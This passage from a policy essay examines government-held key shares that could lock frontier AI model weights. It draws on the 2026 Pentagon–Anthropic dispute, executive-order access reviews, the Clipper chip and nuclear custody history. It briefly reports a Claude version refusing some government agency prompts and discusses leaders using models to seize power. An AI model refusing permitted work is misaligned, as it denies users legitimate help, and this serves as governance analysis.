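The constitutional limits on protecting officials from dismissal are specific to the United States. Britain's AI Security Institute is part of a government department, so a minister commands it much as the commerce secretary commands CAISI. But Parliament could pass an ordinary law creating a regulator with secure tenure, as it has done for surveillance. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a minister's decision to issue an intrusive warrant generally needs a judicial commissioner's approval. The prime minister appoints these commissioners, but usually cannot remove one early without a vote of both Houses of Parliament. *Myers* and *Bowsher* would prevent Congress from keeping such a role in dismissing an executive official. But the British protection is easier to repeal, because the government normally has a majority in the House of Commons.

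The European Union's AI Office is part of the European Commission, whose members may not take instructions from national governments. No national leader can dismiss a commissioner, although the European Parliament can force out the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. EU law can also protect national regulators. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken the law by ending its data protection supervisor's term early. A European keyholder could therefore have a kind of independence that an American one probably could not, although the Commission both writes AI policy and enforces it.

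Both systems face a conflict between using a model and policing it. Axios reported in April that Britain's signals intelligence agency said it had access to Mythos through the AI Security Institute, which would be an obvious choice to hold a British share.

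## How a veto over weights could grow into control of them

A government that holds a required key share can only withhold it, but a company that needs the government's approval will want to know how to get it. The government might ask for a safety test, or for the company to drop certain customers. This leverage is the main objection to giving a government a share. The events of 2026 are a partial test of that objection, because the US government influenced who could use frontier models even though it was not known to hold a key share to any of them.

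### From refusal to conditions

Suppose an agency holds the required share under a run lock, and a company asks it to approve next week's session. The agency can contribute its share, withhold it, or promise to contribute it once the company changes something. No cryptographic design can allow refusals but prevent conditions, because an agency that sets a condition is withholding its share until the company meets it.

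A run lock also gives the agency a way to enforce its conditions, because the program it approves can record who uses the model, limit who may log in and screen what they ask. These controls would help against a chief executive's secret project. But an agency that can require a list of permitted users and a filter for bioweapons can also ask the company to remove someone from the list or to block criticism of the president. It could demand that the company remove a restriction, such as one against helping with mass surveillance.

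A transfer lock gives the agency fewer openings, because the company can go on serving customers from its existing sites while it argues.

How much an agency could extract from a company depends on what a refusal would cost the company. Suppose a model earns $10 million a day and it takes 200 days to overturn an improper refusal in court. The refusal would cost $2 billion, so if the company were sure the agency would carry out a threat to refuse, it would accept any condition that cost less. If it thought the chance was only one in four, it would still accept conditions costing up to $500 million. These concessions wouldn't appear in a count of refusals, because the company would make them before the agency refused anything. Eventually, it might stop proposing anything it expected the agency to dislike.

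At the extreme, the veto becomes control. In the four-holder example, the government needs shares from two of the other three holders to decrypt the weights. If the chief executive and the board would rather contribute their shares on demand than lose the business, the government can decide how the model is run.

The threat to withhold a key share works only if the company would lose less by meeting the demand than from a shutdown, and some companies will accept large losses to keep a principle. A government that uses the model, or whose economy relies on it, would also hurt itself by carrying out the threat.

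### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has made a similar argument about a veto held by a company, Anthropic. The fullest account of the dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. By January 2026, the company's terms for military users allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

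In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to replace its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. It argued that Claude couldn't yet be trusted with autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with surveillance data. According to Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the talks, Anthropic's leaders said at a December meeting that the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception. Michael later described this as an "approval role in the operational decision chain". The California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role beyond its usage policies. Still, a power to refuse can grow in the way Michael described, because whoever can grant exceptions has a say in each case.

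Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He said that the department had other suppliers who "would never hold any veto power" over it, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, which would cut it off from defence work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were inconsistent, because the second implied that the department needed a product that the first treated as a security risk.

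Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and gave departments such as Defense six months to phase it out. He threatened to use "the Full Power of the Presidency" if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out. Just over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company.

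Hegseth thought that a supplier that could refuse certain uses of Claude would gain power over the operations that relied on it. By the same logic, a government agency that could withhold its key share to keep Claude from running would gain power over the company and its customers.

### Two rulings on the designation

The formal designation, dated 3 March, rested on two statutes that different courts review. Anthropic challenged both on 9 March.

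In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The statute covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that definition.

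She also rejected the technical case against the company. Michael had warned in a four-page memorandum that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. But the government had backed away from that claim, and it had not rebutted Anthropic's evidence that the company could not access, change or shut down a model after deployment. The military version had no technical means of enforcing the contractual restrictions, and Anthropic could not see what the department typed into it. On 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about a draft contract to say "we are very close here".

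On 25 September, four weeks after Lin's decision, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which has a broader definition that covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, pointed out that Anthropic admits building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. In its California briefs, the government cited one such incident from 2025, in which an ordinary commercial version refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin found no sign in the record that the agency was dissatisfied with how Anthropic resolved it.

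Anthropic replied that it had no back door or remote kill switch. The majority answered that the company reshapes Claude when it trains each version, and that the department can't rely on systems that "remain trapped in amber", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Good intentions made no difference, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority also disagreed with Lin about motive, finding that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term and not for its views on regulation. It had "no quarrel" with her reading of the narrower statute.

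Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive sabotage, not a supplier's open enforcement of its terms. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, criticises the majority for reducing "deny" to declining to grant or allow something, which any supplier with a restrictive licence does. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, had sided with the government after the California decision, arguing that the ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI reserves control over lawful military uses.

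Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November.

### Executive Order 14409 and the June directive

While the lawsuits continued, the administration set up a review of new models. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. According to the text in the Federal Register, a developer could ask whether an unreleased model counted as a "covered frontier model", give the government early access of up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the trusted partners who would get the model next. As written, the framework therefore covered who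 could use a model first as well as how it was tested.

The order disclaims mandatory licensing only narrowly. The disclaimer stops officials from citing one section of the order as authority for a licence, but a later clause preserves whatever powers agencies have under other laws. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it sets up substantial processes for reviewing models before release.

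Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used one of those other powers, export control. Citing national security, it suspended all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026). The directive applied to foreigners inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by disabling both models for all customers.

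The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day. Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, attributes the reversal to a Commerce review of the security concerns, during which Anthropic worked with the government.

### GPT-5.6 and the unpublished framework

OpenAI received a request rather than an order. On 26 June, while Anthropic's models were still unavailable, it introduced GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", and said it was doing so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had approved a broad release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing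 System*, by Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, sets out this sequence and argues that OpenAI had taken note of what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI might have agreed without that example, and it had already been sharing its plans with the government.

By mid-July, officials were reportedly choosing users more directly. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report, based on two unnamed people, that Anthropic and OpenAI needed government approval for their lists of early partners. The lists cover Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations its Mythos models for cyber defence, and Daybreak, a similar OpenAI programme. The White House described participation as voluntary.

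The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner listed questions that outsiders still could not answer, including who had been able to see the framework and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. A customer excluded under such rules might never learn that the government had objected, let alone why.

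### What a key share would have added

The four episodes suggest what a government key share would have changed if each company had been under a run lock that required it, though none of the parties was arguing about key shares.

| Episode | What officials relied on | What a run lock would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for "all lawful uses" of Claude | Threats to cut off defence business or compel supply | A threat to stop all of Anthropic's services; still no direct way to remove restrictions trained into the weights |
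| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A legal order that Anthropic obeyed | The ability to stop both models, including in-house, even if Anthropic disobeyed |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | OpenAI's agreement | The ability to enforce the limit through the approved program |
| Approval of early partners | Reported insistence on approval | A list of users that the company could not change alone |

The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence that a key share would make existing pressure more dangerous. Anthropic could refuse in February because most of its business did not depend on the department. The designation threatened contracts worth hundreds of millions of dollars or more, according to Anthropic's court filings, but the company could still run Claude for everyone else. A government with a run lock could have stopped the model altogether until Anthropic gave in.

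Courts might not have ended such a stoppage quickly. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court took 30 days to deny Anthropic interim relief and 200 to decide the case. It denied relief partly because it considered the harm a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". A total shutdown would be a stronger case for relief, but judges might still hesitate to second-guess the military during a conflict.

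Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic makes a similar point about American companies generally, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Center for American Progress goes further and imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving one from a rival in which his family has invested. It gives no evidence that this has happened, and concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But a run lock would make such favouritism easier, because the president's agency could let the disfavoured company's approval lapse.

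The events of 2026 could also suggest that a key share would add very little. If the administration already runs a de facto licensing system, as Conner argues, it doesn't need a cryptographic one. It took two of the most capable models off the market for 18 days by sending a letter, and delayed another for 12 days by asking. Constantin's report suggests that decisions about early access had passed to the government by July.

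This is persuasive about companies that obey the law and want to stay on good terms with the administration, but much less so about the leaders a key share is meant to restrain. A chief executive planning to seize power would ignore a request and perhaps an order. An American executive could have used both models in-house without disobeying the June directive, which covered only foreign nationals. Officials also did not always get what they wanted, since Anthropic never accepted the Pentagon's clause, despite the designation.

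The lock would therefore make the most difference when a company's leaders break the law, which is the case it is meant for, and when a law-abiding company resists an improper demand, where it could be abused. It works the same way in both cases, so only the rules about when the keyholder may refuse can distinguish them.

### Could written rules make the power narrower?

A statute could give the agency a key share and limit how the agency uses it. Conner wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. The same limits could apply to a key share, though he isn't proposing one. Thayer, who thinks the Pentagon should have won in California, agrees with Lin that the government can't end judicial review by invoking "national security".

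The contrast between the designation and the GPT-5.6 request supports this approach. The designation required the government to produce a written decision and a supporting memorandum, which two courts examined. The government also had to retreat from some of its claims. Hegseth had told contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, but the Justice Department told the California court that the designation did not stop them from using Claude for work unrelated to the Department of War, as *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports. OpenAI agreed to limit the GPT-5.6 launch, so outsiders had no decision to challenge.

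Deadlines would directly reduce the agency's leverage. In the earlier example, the company stood to lose $2 billion because an improper refusal could last 200 days. If the law ended any refusal after five days unless a judge confirmed it, the company would risk losing $50 million and have far less reason to accept an improper condition. For the deadline to work, someone else, such as the court with a duplicate share, would have to be able to supply the missing key share when time ran out.

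The law would have to cover conditions as well as refusals. It could list the conditions an agency may set, such as a security test or a log of users, and require the agency to publish any that it sets. The list would exclude demands about a customer's politics or the model's opinions. A company that received such a demand could then go to court while its approval stayed in force.

The appeals ruling is a reason for caution about these reforms. The 2018 statute already has much of what reformers ask for. It defines the risk, requires written findings, and lets the department exclude a supplier only if "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". Suppliers are normally entitled to notice and a chance to respond before they are excluded, and they can appeal. The majority still read the definition broadly and accepted that Hegseth could choose what it called a "clean break" instead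 of examining each use of Claude. It treated any failure to give advance notice as harmless because the department had later heard Anthropic's objections and rejected them.

A statute's wording can still matter a great deal. The statute in the California case covers an "adversary" who may "subvert" a system, while the similar 2018 law covers "any person" who may "manipulate" one. Anthropic won the California case, under the narrower wording. A statute that let an agency withhold its share to prevent "serious risk" would invite the broad reading. One that required evidence of a specified act, such as an undeclared training run or a transfer to an unapproved site, would be harder to read that way.

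Officials can also apply pressure outside the written rules. An agency could follow every rule about the share while a White House official reminded the company that its renewal was due next month. The company might not complain, for fear of the official's reaction. A narrow statute would still be better than a vague one, and better than unpublished arrangements, but only if it replaced those arrangements. There is little assurance that it would, since the administration disclaimed licensing on June 2 and ordered two models off limits to foreigners on June 12.

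### When the government already has a copy

A required share is a check only on the company if the government has its own working copy of the model. In January 2025, OpenAI announced that it would install one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories, which all work on American nuclear weapons, would share it. OpenAI's weights went to Los Alamos that year.

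Government staff could run the model on a government machine without the company's approval unless the installation prevented it. They could also read the weights in memory if no enclave hid them. Requiring a key share to unlock the company's copy would not prevent either.

The military's version of Claude is a similar case. Anthropic's evidence that it could not shut down or alter a deployed model helped the company in California because it answered the charge of sabotage. But it also means that Anthropic could not have stopped the department from using its existing version, even for the two purposes the contract prohibited. Claude's trained restrictions might have made it refuse some requests, but otherwise Anthropic had only its contract to rely on.

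Suppose the government has its own working copy of the model and also holds a required key share for the company's copy. It can then run the model alone and stop the company from running it, while the company can't run the model without the government or stop the government from running it. A government threat to refuse also becomes more believable, because the government would keep its own access during a stoppage. In the earlier example, a company that had put the chance of refusal at one in four might now think refusal nearly certain, and the most it would pay to avoid refusal would rise from $500 million towards $2 billion.

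Such an arrangement could help a head of state gain exclusive access to the strongest AI, a danger that Forethought describes. The president's officials could withhold the key share to shut down the company's model for everyone who relied on it, while the government's own copy kept running.

A copy of the weights becomes outdated, however, and a government that wants the next version needs the company to train it and hand it over. This gives the company some bargaining power, though less under a run lock, because the company also needs the government's share to run that version or train it further.

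Congress could reduce the imbalance by locking the government's copy as well. The company could hold a key share required to unlock that copy, so that each side could stop the other, but Hegseth has called this kind of veto unacceptable. A court might hold the share instead. The department would probably object to that too, at least for models used in military operations, where a late approval could lead to deaths. If Congress exempted those models, the lock would not cover the government's most dangerous uses.

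## Two precedents: the Clipper chip and civilian custody of nuclear weapons

The US government has previously tried splitting a key between agencies and keeping weapons out of the military's custody. In the 1990s, the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls. Investigators could decrypt those calls only with key components from two agencies. The administration had abandoned the chip by 1998. From 1947, a civilian commission held the country's atomic bombs, and the military could have them only if the president ordered it. By 1967, the military had custody of every finished bomb.

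### The Clipper chip and its two escrow agents

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, and persuaded the company to switch to a chip that the National Security Agency had designed, according to *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze 2011). Matt Blaze was a researcher at AT&T when this happened. The administration announced the chip, called Clipper, in April 1993.

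Each chip had its own permanent key, a string of 80 binary digits, and the government kept a copy split into two components. *Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning and Smid, explains how the government made these components. Smid managed the programme, and Denning had reviewed it as an outside expert. To recover a key, a computer compared the two components digit by digit, writing 0 where they matched and 1 where they differed. For example, the four-digit components 0110 and 1101 would give the key 1011. This is the same method as splitting a key by addition, but with two possible digits instead of 17, so one component alone reveals nothing about the key.

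The government kept each component with a different escrow agent, an office that stores something until agreed conditions are met. To make a batch of chips, officers from both agents brought random numbers, which they had generated separately, to a secure facility. A workstation mixed these numbers, wrote a new key onto each chip and saved the key's two components, encrypted, on floppy disks. The officers took the disks back to double-locked safes. No person saw a key, but the workstation briefly held each one whole, so users had to trust whoever ran it.

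At the start of every call, the chip sent what the designers called a law enforcement access field. It contained the chip's serial number and the temporary key for that call, which the chip had encrypted with its permanent key. To listen in, investigators would follow these steps:

1. They obtained legal authority for a wiretap, intercepted the call and fed it into a special computer, which read the chip's serial number.
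2. They sent both escrow agents a written request with the serial number, the agency and people involved, and the wiretap's legal basis and duration. A government attorney confirmed that the wiretap was lawful.
3. Two officers from each agent brought that agent's component to the investigators on disk.
4. The computer combined the components into the chip's permanent key, used that to recover the temporary key, and decrypted the call.
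5. The investigators erased the permanent key by the time the wiretap's authorisation ended, and sent both agents a confirmation.

In February 1994, Attorney General Janet Reno named NIST, in the Commerce Department, and the Treasury's Automated Systems Division as the two escrow agents (Department of Justice, *Attorney General Makes Key Escrow Encryption Announcements*, 1994). A thief or a corrupt employee would have had to get into both to obtain a complete key.

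But both agents were in the executive branch, where a president could give them orders. The same was true of the FBI, which was to be the first user, and the Justice Department, which wrote the rules for releasing components and was to audit compliance. NIST later acknowledged, in written answers about the programme, that a working group was looking at organisations outside the Cabinet departments as alternative agents.

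The agents also had very little discretion. Under the attorney general's procedures, they had to release their components once they received a proper certification. They did not judge whether a wiretap was wise, and they had to rely on the investigators and their attorney to confirm that it was lawful. In an ordinary criminal case, the judge asked to approve the wiretap was the only independent person who could refuse.

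### How the government lost the argument over Clipper

In 1994 Blaze found that a user could keep the Clipper chip's strong encryption and still shut the government out. A receiving chip would not decrypt a call until it got an access field that looked valid. It did not have the sending chip's permanent key, so it couldn't check the field's most important contents and relied on a short checksum instead. A computer connected to a chip could use trial and error to find a field that passed this check but was useless to the government. Denning and Smid put the average time at 42 minutes, too slow for a live telephone call but not for e-mail. They expected later devices to lock up after too many bad attempts. NIST (1994) replied that the technology still met the government's basic design objective.

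The government had invited outside cryptographers to examine the secret cipher, and they reported no significant risk that anyone could break it. Blaze's attack targeted the rules for using the cipher, not the cipher itself. An enclave that enforces a lock on model weights could fail in the same way, with sound encryption but a weak check on who may use it. The National Security Agency gave Blaze sample devices and agreed that he could publish whatever he found, a practice that a regulator could copy.

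The bigger problem was that nobody had to use Clipper. Denning and Smid accepted that people determined to avoid government access could choose other encryption. When the government adopted the system as a voluntary standard in February 1994, it acknowledged in the Federal Register (1994) that nearly all the comments from industry and individuals opposed it. AT&T made the only full product, which cost more than $1,000, and the government agreed to buy many units. By August 1995 officials were promoting key escrow in software instead, and NIST invited companies to discuss looser export rules for products that included it. Blaze writes that the government had abandoned Clipper by 1998, and the National Security Agency published the chip's cipher.

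A voluntary lock on weights would have the same weakness, because leaders who meant to misuse a model would train it on chips without the lock. A compulsory lock would be much easier to enforce than a rule about telephones, because only a handful of companies build frontier models, while millions of people might want to encrypt a call.

### *Keys Under Doormats* and the difference between access and refusal

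In the 2010s American and British officials again asked for a way to read encrypted messages. Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues (2015) responded with *Keys Under Doormats*, which became the standard statement of the security case against government access. Blaze was one of its 15 authors, as were Josh Benaloh and Bruce Schneier, whose work on sharing and losing keys came up earlier.

"Keys Under Doormats" argues that government access would undo good security practice. Modern messaging systems make a fresh key for each conversation and then delete it, so a thief who breaks in later can't read old messages. Investigators could read them only if somebody kept a key or left another way in. Access also makes systems more complicated, and complicated systems have more flaws. Whoever stores the access keys becomes a very attractive target. The paper cites the theft of personnel records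 from the US Office of Personnel Management, which showed how much damage one badly protected institution can do to everyone who relies on it. And if a company gives access to one government, others will demand it too.

These objections concern government access. Clipper's two components together formed a spare key, like the backup copy described earlier. Callers didn't need it, so if an escrow agent withheld its component, the call still went ahead, but investigators couldn't decrypt it. A required share instead lets the government refuse to unlock the weights.

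This changes how the objections apply. A thief who stole both Clipper components could recover a chip's permanent key, but one who stole a government's required share would still need the encrypted weights and enough of the company's shares, so the extra keyholder makes theft harder. The argument about complexity still applies in full, because a lock on weights depends on enclaves, attestation and a government service that responds on time. The argument about other governments applies in a different form. If Britain and the European Union also demanded required shares, no new party could read the weights, but two more governments could stop the model. On the earlier assumption that each holder fails to respond on one day in 100, a company that needed all three governments' shares would be unable to unlock its weights on about 11 days a year.

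Backups can also accidentally give one side the power to decrypt the weights alone. A company worried about losing its shares might store copies in a government vault, and the government would then have every share it needed to decrypt the weights. If the government left an emergency copy of its own share with the company, it would lose its veto. Each side therefore has to keep its own backups or give them to a third party that neither side controls.

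The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains that few people had connected the word "escrow" with cryptography before Clipper. The word can hide how Clipper differed from an ordinary escrow, in which the parties can see all the terms and the law sets out the agent's obligations. Clipper's agents were closer to a government filing system, since telephone users had no say in the terms. A company required to give a regulator a key share would be a party to the arrangement and could ask for an agent with legal duties to both sides.

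### Civilian custody of the atomic bomb

Nuclear custody is closer to a required share, because it was meant to keep a weapon from its users. The army built the first atomic bombs, but the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave them to a new Atomic Energy Commission, which took charge at the start of 1947. Its five members were full-time civilians, and the president could dismiss them only for cause. *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), from the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy), describes how President Truman was shocked to learn in April 1947 that the country had only about 13 bombs, none of them assembled.

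Section 6 of the Act let the president order the commission to give bombs to the military for any use he considered necessary "in the interest of national defense". The commission could therefore keep bombs from a general unless the president ordered it to hand them over.

In *Guarding the guardians*, the political scientist Peter Feaver calls this assertive control. Civilians physically keep the weapons from the people who would use them, instead of handing them over and trusting those people to wait for an order. Feaver describes a conflict between wanting nuclear weapons to always work when the president orders their use and wanting them to never go off otherwise. Custody by a separate agency helps with the second aim but makes the first somewhat harder to meet.

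Military leaders objected to civilian custody from the beginning. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975) describes the case Defense Secretary James Forrestal made to Truman in July 1948. Forrestal argued that transferring bombs between two agencies during an enemy attack could cause confusion and delay, and that the crews who would drop the bombs needed to know them well enough to find and repair faults. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, answered that the bomb was not just another weapon, because using it would have enormous political consequences. He added that the scientists improving the bombs could inspect them more efficiently if the commission kept them.

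Truman sided with Lilienthal, although the Soviet Union had begun to blockade Berlin a month earlier. He had told Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" deciding when to drop an atomic bomb. Forrestal's diary also gives the coming election as a reason. In April 1949 Truman told the commission's scientific advisers that the decision would stand as long as he had anything to do with it.

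### How the military got the bombs

By then civilians already had less control over the weapons than it appeared. The commission had too few people to look after the bombs, so the military did most of the work. At one permanent storage site, 11 commission employees worked alongside about 500 military personnel, who guarded, inspected and maintained the weapons. In March 1951 the commission's next chairman, Gordon Dean, told military officials that the commission's custody had become an empty concept.

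Early bombs could be handed over in stages because the nuclear core was a separate capsule, and a bomb could not produce a nuclear explosion until somebody inserted it. Wainstein and colleagues regard this as the key to how the dispute ended. After the Korean War broke out in June 1950, Truman allowed the military to keep the other components at bases abroad, and 89 sets were in Britain by the end of July. For a while, the cores stayed in the United States with the commission, which would have them flown out if the president ordered it.

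That division began to break down on 6 April 1951, when Truman ordered the commission to give the air force nine complete bombs, as the joint chiefs of staff had requested. The bombs went to Guam. Dean had somehow heard about the request and telephoned the White House, but Truman had already decided by the time they met.

Later orders widened the exception. In September 1952 Truman agreed in principle that the military should hold all bombs kept abroad, and as many at home as it needed for "operational flexibility and military readiness". In June 1953 President Eisenhower sent cores to Guam and to aircraft carriers, to match the components already there. In 1954 he approved complete weapons for bases in Britain, Morocco and West Germany. The reason was nearly always that the military wanted bombs next to the aircraft that would carry them. It expected to use many of them in the first days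 of a war, when flights from the United States might not get through.

Wainstein and colleagues print the number of weapons in each agency's hands at the end of each financial year.

| Year | Commission | Military | Military's proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 13 | 0 | 0% |
| 1951 | 429 | 9 | 2% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1955 | 1,499 | 781 | 34% |
| 1957 | 3,578 | 2,250 | 39% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
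| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

The commission usually had more bombs each year than the year before, so it could lose most of its power without ever having to empty its stores.

To keep civilians in charge of the largest weapons, Eisenhower decided in August 1955 that bombs of more than 600 kilotons, about 40 times the power of the one dropped on Hiroshima, would remain in the commission's custody even at military bases. The commission had to post civilian custodians at air bases and on ships, which the armed forces found a nuisance. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson warned that a civilian aboard a warship, even with a good cover story, could reveal to an enemy what the ship was carrying. In 1956 the commission agreed to let military officers act for it during transport and on ships, so a ship's captain could be the custodian of bombs that the commission was meant to keep out of his control.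 In February 1957 Eisenhower extended this arrangement to every base.

Planning for emergencies weakened civilian custody further. The commission thought that an order to release the bombs would reach a storage site 12 minutes after the president's decision. The Defense Department considered this too optimistic, and a practice alert in June 1955 exposed serious delays. In April 1956 Eisenhower approved a system in which the commission's custodians would automatically hand over all its finished bombs if certain commanders declared a defence emergency, without a specific order from the president. In 1960 the government changed the rules so that only the joint chiefs or somebody above them could order the transfer.

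In February 1959 Eisenhower gave the military all the weapons at its bases, including the largest. According to the custody history, the military then had about 82% of the stockpile, though the year-end figures suggest a rather lower share. The commission kept a reserve, which the plan for 1966 reduced to about 1,800 weapons, or 6% of the stockpile. In July 1966 its chairman, Glenn Seaborg, proposed giving up the rest because looking after them duplicated the military's work and the transfer would save 36 jobs and $293,000 a year. President Johnson ordered the transfer in February 1967.

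By that time a separate custodian was no longer practical, because warheads sat on top of missiles in silos and submarines, and a president might have only minutes to decide whether to launch them. Codes had begun to replace possession as the means of control. In 1962 President Kennedy had ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for American warheads in Europe. A unit could keep such a weapon for years but could not arm it until someone higher up sent the code. A required key share works on the same principle, but the code for a warhead comes from the president's own chain of command.

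### Whether the commission ever refused a president

The Atomic Energy Commission resisted the military over custody of weapons, but there is no known case of it refusing a president's order to hand them over. In June 1948 Lilienthal would not accept a joint recommendation to transfer the stockpile, and in 1956 the commission did not want to reopen the question of the largest bombs, so Wilson dropped it for the time being. Each time, the commission was defending an arrangement that the president also wanted, and its objections made no difference once the president changed his mind.

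The commissioners' protection from dismissal did not make them independent of the president, because the law required them to deliver the bombs if he ordered it. Even if the Supreme Court still allowed Congress to protect regulators from dismissal, a regulator holding a key share would be no more independent than the commissioners were if the statute let a president direct the share's use "in the interest of national defense".

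The commission could still make a transfer more visible, because a president who wanted to give the military a bomb had to issue an order to a second agency, where civilians who might object would learn of it. Dean found out about the 1951 request too late to argue against it, although he did have time to telephone. If the law had required the president to hear the commission first, he would at least have had to listen to its chairman.

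### Thor missiles and two governments' keys

Britain and the United States shared control of the Thor, a missile with a range of about 1,500 miles that American forces began sending to Britain in August 1958. Under an agreement from February of that year, the two governments had to decide jointly to launch one. Kirtland Air Force Base's *This week in history US and UK declared Thor IRBMs operational* reports a total of 60 missiles in 20 Royal Air Force squadrons. The SAC Museum's *Douglas SM-75/PGM-17A Thor* notes that British crews operated the missiles and Americans controlled the warheads. A British officer's key started the launch, and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

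Each government could block a launch, but neither could carry one out alone. In the terms used earlier, each had a power to prevent of 100% and a power to initiate of one in three. Two agencies under the same president could have the same figures, but the president could order both to turn their keys. With the Thors, the president had authority over only the American officer and the prime minister over only the British one, so either leader needed the other government's consent to launch.

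This depended partly on trust, because British forces could have overpowered the Americans at their own bases. Under the US military's rule for warheads meant for allied forces, nobody should be able to get at them without permission except through "an act of force". The rule was designed to make any seizure unmistakable, though one was still possible.

The British veto also covered only sixty warheads, about half of one per cent of the American stockpile in mid-1959. A regulator's key share would be similarly limited if it locked one copy of a model's weights while the company had others.

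No crisis ever tested whether one government would refuse the other. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 came closest. The Thors were then at a high state of readiness but played no part in the diplomacy, according to Twigg and Scott (2000). All of them were out of service by September 1963. Their five years of service show that a divided launch system can remain ready for use, but not that it would have held if London and Washington had disagreed.

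### What carries over to model weights

A government share in a company's model resembles the Thor missile arrangement more than Clipper or the commission, because a chief executive and a federal official answer to different people. The resemblance is weaker if the president can threaten the company. Britain was a sovereign state with its own nuclear weapons, so it could refuse to turn its key without fearing that the United States would shut it down. An American company depends on the government for contracts, export permissions and, under a run lock, the use of its own model.

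Physical custody is nearly useless for model weights because they can be copied. If somebody had taken one of the 13 bombs in 1947, a count would have found 12. Copying a model leaves the original in place, so a regulator can't protect weights by putting them in a guarded building and checking that they are still there. The regulator would have to make sure that every copy is encrypted.

Once that is done, a key share gives stronger control than the commission's custody did. Eleven civilians could not have stopped 500 soldiers from taking the bombs they guarded. A company's staff cannot read an encrypted model without the missing share, even if every copy is in their own data centre.

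A mistaken transfer is harder to undo with weights than with bombs, however. The military regularly sent bombs back to the commission for inspection, and a president who regretted a transfer could have reversed it. The nine bombs on Guam were only 2% of the stockpile, and the commission kept control of the rest. Handing over a single decrypted copy of a model, even for one urgent purpose, would permanently end the government's veto over that model. The government could regain a veto only over the next version, and only if the company trained that version under the lock.

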